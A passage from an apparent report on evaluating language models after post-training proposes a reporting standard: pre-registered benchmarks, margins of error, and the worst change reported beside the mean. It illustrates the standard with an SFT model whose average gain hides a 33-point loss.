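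Hardt adds that the stability of those rankings does not extend to suites of many tasks, for the reasons in the paper with Zhang. This is a reason not to use a suite to name an overall winner, but it still makes sense to run the suite and report each benchmark separately, because each comparison between a model and its base then ranks two models on one task. Hardt's argument suggests trusting the direction of a change more than its exact size. A drop of 10 points on one test of instruction following is good evidence that the model got worse at such tasks, but another test might show a drop of 4 or 15.

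### A reporting standard

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark users prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors and justify what a test measures. Those recommendations and the evidence on post-training point to a standard that a developer could follow for any training change:

1. Before seeing the new model's scores, write down the benchmarks, the way of combining them and the largest acceptable loss on each. Publish every result on the list. If a benchmark turns out to be faulty, say so and still give the score.
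2. Test the ability that the training targeted with at least two benchmarks in different formats. Then test abilities that it did not target, including instruction following, knowledge, reading, coding and safety, as well as whatever the model's users do most. Include some questions that the model can't have seen.
3. Run both models with the same prompts, answer extractor, tools, number of attempts and limit on length. If a strict and a lenient extractor disagree, give both scores.
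4. Give every score with its number of questions and its margin of error, and say how many answers changed in each direction.
5. Put the worst change beside the mean.
6. Read a sample of the replies behind the largest gain and the largest loss.

Developers may disagree about which benchmarks to report. One way to limit their freedom is a rule from *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which took the headline tables of five leading developers' release reports and kept the benchmarks that at least two of the developers used. This makes it harder to pick only favourable tests, but it also favours fashionable benchmarks, so the developer would have to add tests of neglected skills, such as work in other languages.

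The fifth item would have greatly changed the assessment of the model that Huan and colleagues trained with SFT on long mathematical reasoning. That model gained 4.2 points on average over twelve benchmarks, which sounds like a modest general improvement, but its worst change was a loss of 33.4 points. The RL model gained 18.2 points on average, and its worst change was a gain of 0.8. The worst change also needs a margin of error, since one of many scores will usually fall by chance. On ten independent benchmarks, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, an unchanged model's worst result will be a drop of about 2.3 points on average.

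Finally, claims about a model should not go beyond the benchmarks it was tested on. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that any benchmark is finite and tied to a context, so it cannot represent general ability. A larger suite covers more but has the same limit. For the SFT model, an accurate claim would be that training raised scores on three of four mathematics benchmarks by 25 to 39 points and lowered them on six of eight other benchmarks, by as much as 33 points.
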